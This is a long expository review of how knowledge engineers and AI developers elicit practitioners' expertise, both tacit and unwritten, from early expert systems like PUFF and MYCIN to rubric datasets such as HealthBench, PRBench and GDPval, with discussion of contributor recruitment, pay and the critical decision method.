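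Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, used the term "knowledge engineer" for someone who questions an expert, puts the answers into a form a program can use, runs the program on cases and returns to the expert with its mistakes. He thought that much of what experts know stays private because they are unable, rather than unwilling, to explain it. But he believed that another person could uncover it by patiently taking the expert through many specific problems.

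His example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. Engineers worked through 100 cases with one lung specialist and produced 55 rules, none of which appeared in a medical textbook. Gaps and contradictions in the rules sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the specialist. On 150 further cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the team defined a match. The project took less than 50 hours with the specialist and less than 20 weeks of one engineer's time.

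Few projects went so smoothly. *Methodological preliminaries to the development of an expert system* (Hoffman, 1984) quotes a 1981 warning by Richard Duda and John Gaschnig that a few hundred rules could take several months of an expert's time, and even more of the system builder's. They called the problem a bottleneck, and its standard name became "the knowledge acquisition bottleneck", a phrase usually credited to Feigenbaum. But *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, which D'Agapeyeff wrote from experience at a commercial firm, says that elicitation could be simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. PUFF was probably one of the easier cases, because an instrument had already measured most of what mattered about the patient.

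### Correcting a rule in MYCIN

MYCIN, another Stanford program, advised doctors on antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. In plain words, rule 184 was:

- **If** the organism's category is unknown, and it is gram-negative (it loses the violet dye in a standard stain), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen,
- **then** count this as weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

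*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes a session in which a doctor corrected MYCIN using TEIRESIAS, a program Davis wrote so that experts could make such corrections without a programmer. MYCIN had concluded that *Pseudomonas* was a likely cause of an infection, and the doctor disagreed. TEIRESIAS displayed rule 184. The doctor thought the rule was correct but that its first condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have inferred that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

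TEIRESIAS then listed two rules that could have led to that conclusion and marked the condition on which each had failed. The doctor found nothing wrong with either rule and agreed that neither applied to this patient. A rule was missing, so the doctor typed one in: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood without a known source elsewhere) and the sample comes from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of strength 0.8 for the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misread these two conditions as four, including one that the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor began removing the extra ones.

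The doctor only had to supply one rule that would correct one wrong answer about one patient, not explain blood infections in general. Davis thought this focus would help experts state rules that nobody had stated before. His session doesn't test that idea, because he had created the fault by deleting an existing rule. The 0.8 is also questionable. Shadbolt notes in *Eliciting Expertise*, a practical guide to the field, that even expert physicians cannot accurately judge probabilities in their own specialty.

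### Interviews and thinking aloud

Most knowledge engineers started with an interview. In the structured version that Shadbolt recommends, the expert first outlines the task, the factors that matter and the main rules. The interviewer then asks a small set of fixed questions about each rule. Interviewers ask "Why would you do that?" to turn a remark into a rule and "Is that always the case?" to find its limits, and they ask for an unusual case to bring out exceptions. In one of Shadbolt's transcripts, a geologist mentions looking at a rock's grain size. When the interviewer asks why, the geologist explains that fine grains mean the rock cooled fast, near the surface. The interviewer then asks whether there is anything besides coarse and fine, and the geologist adds glasses, which cooled too fast to have any visible structure.

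This works less well for anything that has become automatic. Experts then tend to say that the answer is obvious or that they don't know how they do it, or they give a wrong reason. Shadbolt says it is common for an expert to give a perfectly valid decision and then a spurious justification for it. One partial safeguard is "teachback", in which the interviewer explains the method back to the expert, who corrects the explanation. This catches the interviewer's misunderstandings, but if the expert's own account was mistaken, both of them may end up accepting it.

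In the think-aloud method, the expert works on a real problem and says whatever comes to mind, instead of describing how they work. The engineer then analyses the transcript, which psychologists call a protocol. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed the theory behind the method and wrote its standard handbook. Thinking aloud can reveal the order in which an expert considers things, the standards they apply and the points where they change course.

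It can also miss things, as a second transcript in Shadbolt's guide shows. A geologist picks up a specimen, notes that it is coarse-grained with some big crystals, and almost at once names it as Shap granite, "because everybody's seen" it. The geologist then carefully describes at length the pink colour, the cleavage, the quartz and the flakes of black mica. An engineer could write a good rule from that description, but most of it came after the geologist had recognised the rock, so it may list what Shap granite looks like rather than the features the geologist recognised it by.

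Talking while working can also spoil the performance, just as thinking about every gear change can make someone drive worse. It tires people, and there is time for only a few cases. If a nurse does it at a bedside, the patient can hear. Knowledge engineers sometimes had a second expert comment instead, which leaves the first free to work, but the commentary is then a colleague's guess at what the first is thinking. The critical decision method, an interview about a past incident, avoids some of these problems.

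### Grids, cards and difficult cases

Shadbolt calls interviews and thinking aloud "natural" methods, because experts explain and demonstrate their work anyway. In "contrived" methods, the expert does something unfamiliar.

The psychologist George Kelly devised the repertory grid in the 1950s to study how people see those around them. The interviewer shows the expert three examples and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The answer is a construct, a distinction with two ends. The expert then rates every example on every construct.

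An adjuster might compare three invented claims for stolen goods, none with a receipt. The first is for a £450 camera lens, and the claimant still has the papers for the camera it fits. The second is for an inherited necklace worth £8,000, with two photographs. The third is for a £1,200 laptop bought a month ago, and the claimant won't ask the shop for a duplicate receipt. Asked how each claim differs from the other two, the adjuster says that the necklace is the only item that didn't come from a shop, so papers must once have existed for the others. The adjuster singles out the laptop because its owner is stalling, and the lens because the sum is too small to fight over. The adjuster then rates each claim from 1 to 5 on these constructs and on the verdict.

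| Construct (1 to 5) | Lens | Necklace | Laptop | Distance from verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers unlikely to exist – papers easy to get | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Claimant helpful – claimant stalling | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Small loss – large loss | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Verdict: pay now – insist on proof | 1 | 4 | 5 | |

The last column adds up the differences between each construct's ratings and the verdict's. The claimant's conduct matches the verdict most closely, followed by the size of the loss. The availability of papers, which the policy wording is about, matches it least. Three claims are far too few to settle anything, but the grid shows which claim to try next. Suppose someone is evasive about losing a £15 pair of sandals. If the adjuster insists on proof, conduct outweighs size, and if she pays, the reverse is true.

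The adjuster never had to state a rule. A grid is good at bringing out distinctions that people use but wouldn't think to list. It doesn't cover the order of steps or what to do when a phone call goes badly, and it can only produce constructs that the chosen examples call for. Fraud isn't among the constructs here because none of these claims looks fraudulent.

Card sorting is quicker. The expert sorts a pack of cards, each naming an item, into piles and labels the piles, then sorts them again on a different basis until they run out of ideas. Shadbolt's geologist sorted 18 igneous rocks in seven ways, including by colour, density and silica content. Combining the sorts gives a rule for each rock, although the one for andesite has seven conditions, several of them redundant. The sorts also show where the expert has left a distinction unstated. Dunite, lherzolite and peridotite were in the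 same pile all seven times, so whatever the geologist uses to tell them apart was missing. Cards can also show pictures, which helps when experts recognise something they can't name. But sorting encourages neat categories, and experts may drop the caveats they would add in conversation. Shadbolt advises recording what they mutter while they sort.

Other tasks make the expert's usual work harder. In the limited information task, the expert starts with almost nothing and has to ask for each fact. An expert in industrial lighting, told only that the problem was in manufacturing, asked about the material, the object's size, how many surfaces needed inspecting, what the fault looked like and the colour of the wood. The engineer learns from these questions what the expert wants to know and in what order, which a finished file seldom shows. But the engineer must know the field well enough to answer,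 and each session covers only one case.

The method of tough cases studies experts as they work on problems they find hard. Hoffman watched two interpreters of aerial images puzzle over a radar picture of what turned out to be an abandoned airfield. Plants growing through the tarmac made the runway look bright on radar, when it should have looked dark. The pair proposed and dropped several explanations before comparing the pattern with other airfields nearby. Experts rarely reason so openly about routine cases. But tough cases are rare, and experts may handle them differently from routine ones.

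### Comparing the methods

Hoffman was among the first to measure what such methods produce, and he presented the results to a wider audience in a 1987 article in *AI Magazine*. For one task, he compiled 1,427 statements from published guides to aerial photographs and had an expert correct them aloud. For another, experts studied a pair of photographs for one minute without maps or background information, then discussed them for ten minutes from memory and for five more while looking at them again. He counted the statements that expressed or changed an inference, such as an estimate of rainfall based on the appearance of the land.

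| Task | Who took part | Time | Inferences per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting published statements | One expert | About 10 hours | 1.2 |
| Photographs without background | Two experts | 15 minutes per pair | 1.9 and 2.9 |
| Tough case | An expert and an experienced colleague | About an hour | 1.8 |

These figures are weak evidence for comparing the methods. The expert who scored 1.9 produced 15 inferences from one pair of photographs and 52 from another, a larger difference than the one between methods. The units also differ, since a correction to a reference list is a settled opinion, while the tally for the tough case includes hunches that the pair working on it later gave up. Hoffman's 1.2 also leaves out about 60 hours spent compiling the list.

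The expert's edits to the list are a more useful result. The expert changed or deleted 431 of the statements, about 30%, and added 209. Many changes were small. For example, the guides said that certain dunes sometimes occur in clusters, and the expert changed this to "usually". The edits reflect only one person's experience, but they suggest that asking practitioners to correct the official text is a good way to find norms that differ from it. An adjuster could correct a claims manual in the same way.

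*The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) reviews a series of larger experiments that Burton, Shadbolt and others ran in Britain. The core design compared four techniques. Each participant did either a structured interview or thinking aloud, and then either card sorting or laddering, in which expert and interviewer draw a hierarchy of concepts by asking for examples, alternatives and common features. The researchers rewrote the results as if-then rules, counted the clauses and divided by the total time spent on the session and the rewriting. They began with 32 geology students and 32 geography students. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) then repeated the comparison with eight experts on flint tools and eight on pottery.

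Thinking aloud was the least efficient technique, but it produced knowledge that was hard to get in other ways. The contrived techniques did well and tended to bring out different things from the natural ones, which is a reason to use one of each. Experts often disliked the contrived techniques. *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, by Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, compared interviews, twenty questions and card sorting, and Shadbolt cites it in reporting that an expert's opinion of a technique is no guide to its value. A practitioner may therefore have contributed a lot in a session they felt went badly.

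In the student experiments, unlike those with experts, teachers could supply a complete answer to check the results against. Each geology student stated only about 30% of that answer, but they misidentified very few rocks when thinking aloud, so they evidently used far more than they said. Together, the 32 students covered the subject well. If each person mentioned a random 30% of what mattered, three people would cover about 66% (1 − 0.7³) and seven about 92%. Those percentages are optimistic because real gaps are unlikely to be random, since every interview will miss whatever everyone takes for granted.

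In another experiment, 29 knowledge engineers received transcripts of a doctor diagnosing a patient with a respiratory complaint. One group also received a ready-made model of how diagnosis works, another received a general scheme for classifying knowledge, and a third received neither. The third group found 75% of the diseases in the material, compared with 55% for the group with the diagnostic model and 50% for the group with the general scheme. The groups had only 9 to 11 members, and nobody had repeated the study when Shadbolt and colleagues reviewed it. They found the result awkward because they favoured such models themselves, and suggested that an unfamiliar model may slow people down at first. Still, an interviewer who arrives with a theory of how nurses think risks hearing only what fits it.

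Burton and colleagues put people who knew nothing about the subject through elicitation as if they were experts, and these people built plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. The number of rules a session yields, and how sensible they look, are therefore poor evidence that it has captured any expertise. A simple control would be to question a few intelligent outsiders in the same way and note where the practitioners' answers differ.

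### Three objections

Psychologists had already found reasons to distrust what people say about their own judgements. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes one of their experiments, in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices using common beliefs about what makes a good reason, which is why outsiders often offer the same explanation. The knowledge bases that Burton's outsiders built fit this argument rather well.

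Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that how accurately people report their thinking depends on what they are asked and when. In their theory, people can report thoughts while attending to them, and doing so does little to change the thinking except slow it down. People asked later why they did something may never have attended to the cause, and would then have to infer it. Many of Nisbett and Wilson's examples involved questions of this kind.

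The reply is a convincing defence of thinking aloud, but it concedes a lot. "Why would you do that?", the standard question for turning a remark into a rule, invites experts to infer their reasons instead of reporting them. Thinking aloud avoids that question but misses anything the expert doesn't notice, which may include the look of a grey patient. The grid and the limited information task partly avoid this problem because they record choices as well as explanations. If an adjuster's ratings follow the claimant's manner, they suggest that manner affects her judgement, even if she insists that only the paperwork counts.

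The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart raised a more basic objection in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that people follow rules as beginners but, with experience, come to recognize what to do from a situation's similarity to thousands of earlier ones. In their view, an engineer who presses experts for rules makes them answer as beginners, with rules they remember but no longer use. As evidence, the brothers had a chess master play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him. He still played at least as well as his opponent.

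PUFF is evidence against the strongest version of the Dreyfus argument, since its 55 rules came close to matching expert diagnoses whether or not the specialist thought in rules. But PUFF started from measurements, and the argument is most persuasive where the skill lies in noticing. For example, a program that can't tell when skin is grey can't use a rule about grey skin.

Starting in 1986, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years in AI laboratories studying the engineers. She found that they tended to think of knowledge as a substance inside one expert's head, which they could extract and transfer. They relied on what experts told them about their work and seldom watched them do it. When the engineers described their own jobs, they talked about programming and left out much of the meetings, teaching and upkeep that filled their days. Forsythe argued that they did the same when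 modelling other people's work, leaving out social and practical knowledge before anyone had decided whether it mattered.

Her criticism applies directly to unwritten norms. The Copenhagen nurses talked about calling doctors they liked, and an engineer collecting rules about deterioration would probably have dismissed those remarks as gossip. It might be right to keep such preferences out of a model, but someone should make that decision deliberately.

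### From rule bases to training data

The knowledge engineers needed a set of rules that a program could execute. A language model can learn from cases, choices between responses and ordinary prose, so it doesn't need much of the work that made expert systems slow to build. Experts don't have to put a number on the strength of the evidence, and two statements can conflict, as people's statements often do, without breaking the program. For this reason, *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026), which pairs an expert with a questioner, keeps the resulting talk as prose reasoning.

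The change may also overturn the ranking of techniques. Burton and colleagues included the time it took to convert a transcript into rules. This weighed heavily against thinking aloud and favoured card sorts and ladders, whose results are already structured. If developers can use a lightly edited transcript, they avoid most of that work, so the 1990 results don't show that thinking aloud is a poor way to collect training data.

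Recording an expert's explanation in prose instead of rules doesn't correct misreporting. A spurious justification may do more harm in prose than in a rule, because a fluent explanation is harder to doubt. A practitioner who mentions only a third of the information she uses will also leave the other two thirds out of a transcript. Preference pairs don't depend on anyone's explanation, but they can't convey a cue that the case writer left out.

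Language models have made the problem of plausible outsiders worse. Their training covers the textbooks and plenty of common sense, so they can produce a convincing list of nursing or claims-handling norms before anyone has spoken to a nurse or an adjuster. Developers should collect the model's answers before interviewing practitioners. If the practitioners' answers only repeat the model's, the interviews have added little, however expert those answers sound.

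Errors are also harder to trace in a model trained on thousands of examples than they were in MYCIN. When MYCIN named the wrong organism, a doctor could follow the error to one condition in rule 184 and from there to a missing rule. If a trained model pays a claim that an adjuster would refuse, she can correct the answer, but she can't trace the error because the model has no written rules to inspect.

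## Recruiting practitioners and organising their work

The engineers who built PUFF relied on one lung specialist. AI developers now recruit hundreds of professionals, mostly to write test cases and the criteria for scoring a model's answers. With more contributors, one person's quirks matter less, but recruiting more hospital consultants won't teach a developer the norms of night nurses.

### Who counts as an expert

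Researchers often don't say whom they mean by "expert". Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on machine-learning systems, found by searching titles for terms such as "domain expert" and "non-expert". Fifty-one contained no explicit definition, and for 29 papers Díaz and Smith couldn't infer one either. The "experts in biology" in one paper were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The most common identifiable qualifications were profession (31 papers), a degree or certificate (30), and work experience (20).

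A licence or degree is easy to check, but it shows that someone has learned the written rules, not the unwritten ones. A nurse, for example, qualifies before she has learned the norms of her first ward. Díaz and Smith cite a 2019 study in which social work graduate students and members of the local community labelled tweets that might predict violence. The community members noticed details about gangs that the students missed, even though the students had degrees and some training from the community members. Requiring a licence can also bring in the wrong profession. Most American paralegals don't need one, so a developer who wants paralegals but requires a licence will probably get attorneys.

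Years in the job are a better sign, but someone who has spent twenty years on one ward may know only that ward's norms, and may follow them too automatically to describe them easily. It also matters when people last did the job. A nurse who moved into hospital management in 2015 has an impressive CV but would be describing night shifts from eleven years ago.

Developers can also ask practitioners which colleagues they go to with a difficult case. This suits unwritten norms well, since colleagues are the people who expect each other to follow them. But it favours people who fit in, so a nurse who thinks the whole ward waits too long to call may get no nominations. Managers' nominations have a different bias. Head nurses picked the participants in the Copenhagen study and may have chosen people they trusted to talk to an outsider.

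Measured performance seems the fairest way to choose practitioners if a good measure exists. Claims settled per week would be a poor measure for choosing adjusters, just as it is for training a model. A developer could test nurses on old cases with known outcomes, although the files would lack the cues that nobody recorded.

It seems sensible to recruit from several workplaces, first checking that candidates currently do the job and then asking their colleagues who is good at it. Each judgement should include the contributor's job and workplace. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), which analyses a medical dataset, had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases they graded. A similar gap in the Copenhagen data would have hidden the difference between medical and surgical nurses.

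### Staff and their supervisors

A developer who approaches a hospital will probably meet a manager first. She knows the protocol, can speak for the department and may sincerely believe that her nurses report every score of 3, but the nurses know that they wait for 7. A claims manager reads the file after the adjuster has decided, and did not hear how the claimant sounded on the phone. An attorney cannot judge the documents that the paralegal left in the box.

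Supervisors are still worth recruiting, because they see results across hundreds of cases. Someone who reviews every death on the ward is more likely than any one nurse to notice if waiting harms patients. A developer can learn the norm from the nurse and then ask the supervisor to help judge whether a model should learn it.

Recent datasets have drawn heavily on senior professionals. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 collection of medical conversations, relied on physicians. PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions from the data company Scale AI, required everyone who contributed to its legal half to have a law degree, which excludes most paralegals.

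*GDPval*, also from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations and does include registered nurses. To choose the occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of American GDP. From each sector they took the occupations with the highest total wages, usually five, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. They used a language model to classify tasks as digital or not, and registered nurses met the threshold, which may be surprising given how much of nursing is hands-on. The list includes lawyers but not paralegals, and its finance and insurance group includes customer service representatives but not claims adjusters.

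Even the nurses who contributed to GDPval may not be the ones who work night shifts. Contributors needed at least four years in their occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility, and they averaged 14 years of experience. The paper profiles one nursing contributor with more than 18 years of expertise and skills in case management, quality assurance and professional education. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded physical tasks, communication between individuals and anything involving "extensive tacit knowledge". Deciding whether to phone a doctor about a patient who looks grey involves all three.

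Wider surveys suggest that benchmarks also miss occupations other than nursing. In Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task with at least five benchmark prompts. These include 5 of 7 legal occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells training data, so it gains from pointing out gaps, but GDPval's own list of occupations supports the general picture. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, a set of 83 newer tasks that adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44. The examples it gives are bioinformatics scientists, environmental scientists and purchasing managers, so the expansion doesn't obviously extend to bedside care or claims handling.

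### The making of HealthBench, PRBench and GDPval

Developers built all three datasets to test models, but they can use the same kinds of judgement as a reward in training.

| | HealthBench | PRBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 262 physicians | 182 legal and finance professionals | At least 5 people per occupation |
| Material | 5,000 conversations | 1,100 conversations | 1,320 tasks |
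| Basis for scoring | 48,562 written criteria | 19,356 written criteria | Professionals rank finished work |

HealthBench's physicians had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations came from synthetic generation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. The physicians' judgement therefore shaped HealthBench mainly through its grading criteria. A typical conversation has 11, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese dataset. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many, including one on when to refer someone for emergency care. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and about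 85% of the criteria it applied were specific to one conversation.

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked professionals for questions that they, their colleagues or their clients would want answered, and discouraged exam-style questions. Finance contributors needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. Each contributor wrote 10 to 30 criteria per question, placed each criterion on a six-level scale from critically important to critically detrimental, and then gave it a weight between −10 and 10. A second expert edited the rubric and sent comments back, and software checked it against the project's rules. Experts who hadn't written the task then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

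OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of GDPval's applicants, who had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Contributors based tasks on their own past work. Each task included a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. A language model screened each submission for problems, such as a task that appeared to take only five minutes. A generalist, a reviewer from the same occupation and another expert then reviewed the task, and the contributor revised it between reviews. Each task received at least three human reviews, with an average of five. OpenAI chose most reviewers from contributors who had written especially good tasks, so it selected them for measured performance in writing tasks rather than in their occupations.

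### Where norms enter and where reviewers remove them

Suppose an adjuster is writing criteria for a claim that includes a £15 pair of sandals. She writes: "Doesn't press for a receipt for the sandals, because the claimant has been straightforward." This unwritten norm enters the data because she was free to choose the case and define a good answer. She can also express norms through weights. If she puts −9 on demanding the receipt and −2 on getting the sandals' price wrong, she conveys a priority that no claims manual contains.

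Her criterion then has to pass review. Akyürek and colleagues wanted each criterion to test one thing, contain everything needed to score it, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on the verdict. People may disagree about who is "straightforward", so a reviewer would probably shorten her criterion to "Doesn't ask for a receipt for the sandals." That is easier to score and still right for this claim, but it omits the reason for not asking. A model trained on many such criteria might learn that cheap items never need receipts, and would then pay the evasive claimants whom the adjuster would have challenged.

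The rubrics in *PanCanBench* (2026), on pancreatic cancer, are meant to be simple enough for a pre-medical undergraduate to apply without expert judgement. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 3 of the team's 14 clinicians audited the evidence behind each criterion. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians wrote and weighted criteria without a transparent rationale, and generates its own automatically from published guidelines.

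The objection is fair, since nobody can check a weight that rests on one doctor's opinion. But a rubric drawn entirely from published guidelines can't include unwritten norms. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes a more promising format, in which every criterion has a written justification and cites a guideline only where appropriate. A nurse could then write "no written source; most of us on this ward do it", and a developer could decide later how to treat that criterion.

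A second expert's edits can also remove a norm, especially a local one. A reviewer from a surgical ward might read "wait until the score reaches 7" as a mistake and correct it to 4. That edit might protect patients, but it would also erase the evidence that the two wards differ. Developers who want unwritten norms should therefore keep the criteria that reviewers delete, along with the reviewers' reasons. In PRBench, the experts rejected about 6% of criteria, and some of those may have been local customs rather than errors.

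GDPval's occupational reviewers checked that another member of the occupation could complete each task from the context supplied. This is useful because it makes task writers record things their colleagues would already know. But once the request explains how an office does things, the task tests whether a model can follow an instruction rather than whether it can apply the norm without being told. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried shorter requests, averaging 42% of the original length, which left out details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on them and had trouble working out the missing context.

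The blind comparison at the end of GDPval is probably the easiest way to get an unwritten norm into AI training. Graders from the occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work and explained their choices. Their rankings can be used like preference pairs, so nobody has to turn them into rules first.

Criteria from experts are still worth having even when they have been heavily edited. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a finding that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised the accuracy of automated judges by about 27%.

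### Pay and conditions

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing that offered experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to audit how a model builds portfolios and plans retirements. So either most contractors earn much less per hour than these advisers, or they typically work for an hour or so a day.

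A Chinese feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes the work of Katya, a content marketer who had lost her job to ChatGPT. She saw an advertisement for copywriting paying from $45 an hour, and an AI interviewed her. Mercor then offered her work if she passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing ideal answers and listing detailed criteria. Each task took hours. Managers called the customer only "the client" and didn't say what the project was for.

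Katya liked the work and thought the pay was good. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and Mercor later cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted because she was afraid of losing that job too, and worked until she had to sleep. Like most of the workers in the article, she asked to appear under a pseudonym because she feared reprisals.

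These conditions affect the data as well as the workers. Someone who expects the project to vanish has a reason to log as many hours as possible, even when too tired to judge well. Workers who don't know what their answers are for also can't tailor them, the way a nurse would explain a worrying patient differently to a student and to a surgeon. Insecure work affects who applies, too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Of these, the full-time workers are the most likely to know their workplace's current norms, but they have the least time.

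### Reasons to hold back

Practitioners who think they are training their replacement have a reason to say less. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran) cites earlier research suggesting that experts may withhold or obscure what they know for fear of losing their power or their jobs. A polite, correct textbook answer is more damaging than an outright refusal, because it looks like cooperation and the developer may never notice what is missing. The temptation to hold back is probably stronger for an insurer's own adjusters than for a contractor who has already left the trade.

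Confidentiality limits what even willing contributors can share. An adjuster can't hand over a real claim file, and a paralegal can't describe a client's case in detail, so contributors change the facts or invent a case. An invented case contains only the cues that the contributor thought to include. If an adjuster doesn't realise that she is swayed by how quickly claimants return her calls, she will leave that detail out. OpenAI avoided part of this problem in GDPval by excluding tasks that required personally identifiable information, but that also excludes much of what nurses and adjusters do.

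People may also be afraid to admit taking shortcuts. A nurse who waits for a score of 7 before calling may say that she calls at 3, as the protocol requires, and a model trained on her answer would learn the protocol instead of her practice. The model might even be safer than the nurse, but its developer would be wrong to believe that it had learned how nurses judge, and would be puzzled when nurses found its alerts useless.

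Paying by the task rewards speed. GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a model's work on a task. A grader paid a flat fee per comparison could quadruple her hourly pay by deciding in under half an hour, most easily by looking at the formatting. Authors paid a flat fee would have a similar reason to choose simple cases and reuse their criteria. Hourly pay removes that pressure but rewards slow work, which gives a platform a reason to install monitoring software like Katya's.

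### Getting franker answers

Anonymity is the first remedy to try. The Copenhagen nurses admitted ignoring the protocol after researchers promised them anonymity, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the promise mattered. Practitioners also have to believe the promise, so a developer should store names separately from answers and give the employer neither. It should also remember that recording a nurse's sex and shift identifies him if he is the only man working nights on his ward.

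If the developer only needs to know how common a shortcut is, it can protect each person by randomising some of the answers. This is a variant of a method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Suppose sixty nurses each roll a die in private before answering whether they usually wait beyond a score of 3. Those who roll a 1 say "yes" whatever the truth, those who roll a 6 say "no", and the rest answer honestly. The die will make about ten nurses say "yes" and ten say "no". If 34 say "yes" in total, about 24 of the 40 honest answers were "yes", or 60%. Nobody can tell whether a particular nurse's "yes" was honest or required by the die. With only 60 people, the estimate could easily be 10 percentage points out, and it doesn't show when or why they wait.

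Asking people about their colleagues gets more detail than asking about themselves. If the question is "What would most nurses here do with a score of 4?", a nurse can describe a shortcut without admitting to taking it. This kind of question also suits unwritten norms because they are shared. However, the answers are partly guesswork, and people may assume that everyone else works as they do. It helps to ask several people on the ward the same question and see whether their descriptions match.

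Paying for time, at no less than the practitioner's normal wage, should reduce the incentive to rush, though there is little evidence on how much it would improve the data. Agreeing on a fixed number of paid hours in advance would also have spared Katya from working on Sunday night. Díaz and Smith found that papers rarely mentioned pay, which makes it hard to compare datasets by how their makers paid people.

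Giving practitioners a say in how the model will be used addresses the fear of replacement more directly. An adjuster might agree to help build a tool that drafts letters for her but not one that decides claims. Such influence is rare. Díaz and Smith counted only four instances in the papers they reviewed of experts helping to decide what a system should predict or how people should use it. The evidence that giving practitioners this influence helps is suggestive at best. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2021 study of a hiring system in which developers and human resources staff learned from each other and developed a way of working that combined AI with the staff's expertise.

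Their own research suggests that the organisation matters as well as the interviewer. Over four years at a large fashion company, they compared two projects by the same AI developers, one that succeeded in eliciting what staff knew and one that failed. Elicitation worked better when it was clear whose job the task was, when the task was central to that job, and when people did it in much the same way. Calling the doctor is central to a ward nurse's work, but wards do it differently, so a developer should expect to recruit on each ward separately. Asking a manager to order the nurses to take part is unlikely to help. Narayanan and colleagues cite research in which appealing to people's superiors failed to win their cooperation, partly because they saw it as unfair. Another study they cite found that lower-status professionals were more effective at gaining higher-status colleagues' cooperation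 when they took on some of the unpleasant work.

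## Interviewing practitioners about real incidents

In the critical decision method (CDM), an interviewer asks a practitioner about one real incident they handled and goes over it several times, with different questions each time. Most adjusters would probably recite the manual if asked instead how they judge claims in general. CDM is part of cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, goals and decisions behind skilled work.

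The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method (CDM) in the 1980s while studying how fire officers make decisions under time pressure. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the method and its theory. The team concluded that experienced officers seldom weigh options against each other. They recognise a situation as a familiar type, which gives them a sense of what they can achieve, what to watch for and what to do first. One officer, trying to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, considered three pieces of equipment one at a time without comparing them. He thought of the usual harness and realised it wouldn't work, rejected a second piece of equipment, then thought of a ladder belt, imagined using it and went ahead.

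If experts work like this, most of their skill lies in sizing up the situation. A CDM interviewer therefore spends much of the interview asking what the person noticed and how their view of the case changed.

### The interview step by step

The interviewer and the practitioner first agree on an incident in which a less experienced colleague might have failed. Klein and MacGregor usually looked for incidents from the previous three months, although they found that people still remembered critical incidents clearly after a year or more. They also looked for errors, because a mistake can reveal a lot about how someone uses their knowledge. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024), a guide for management researchers, adds that the practitioner must have made the decision personally and that it must have affected the outcome.

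The practitioner then tells the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts only if the account strays from the incident. Next, the interviewer tells the story back and asks for corrections, and together they draw a timeline. The order of events matters more than the exact times. In one study that Brown and colleagues describe, the interviewer asked emergency commanders to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and name the key scenes.

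Interviewers mark each point on the timeline where the practitioner's assessment changed. Klein and MacGregor distinguish two kinds of change. In an elaboration, new information makes the existing goal more specific. In a shift, the practitioner replaces the goal with another, as when a fire officer realises that the crew can't put the fire out and must get the residents out of the building. Shifts are especially useful to an interviewer because the practitioner noticed something that was enough to overturn their earlier view.

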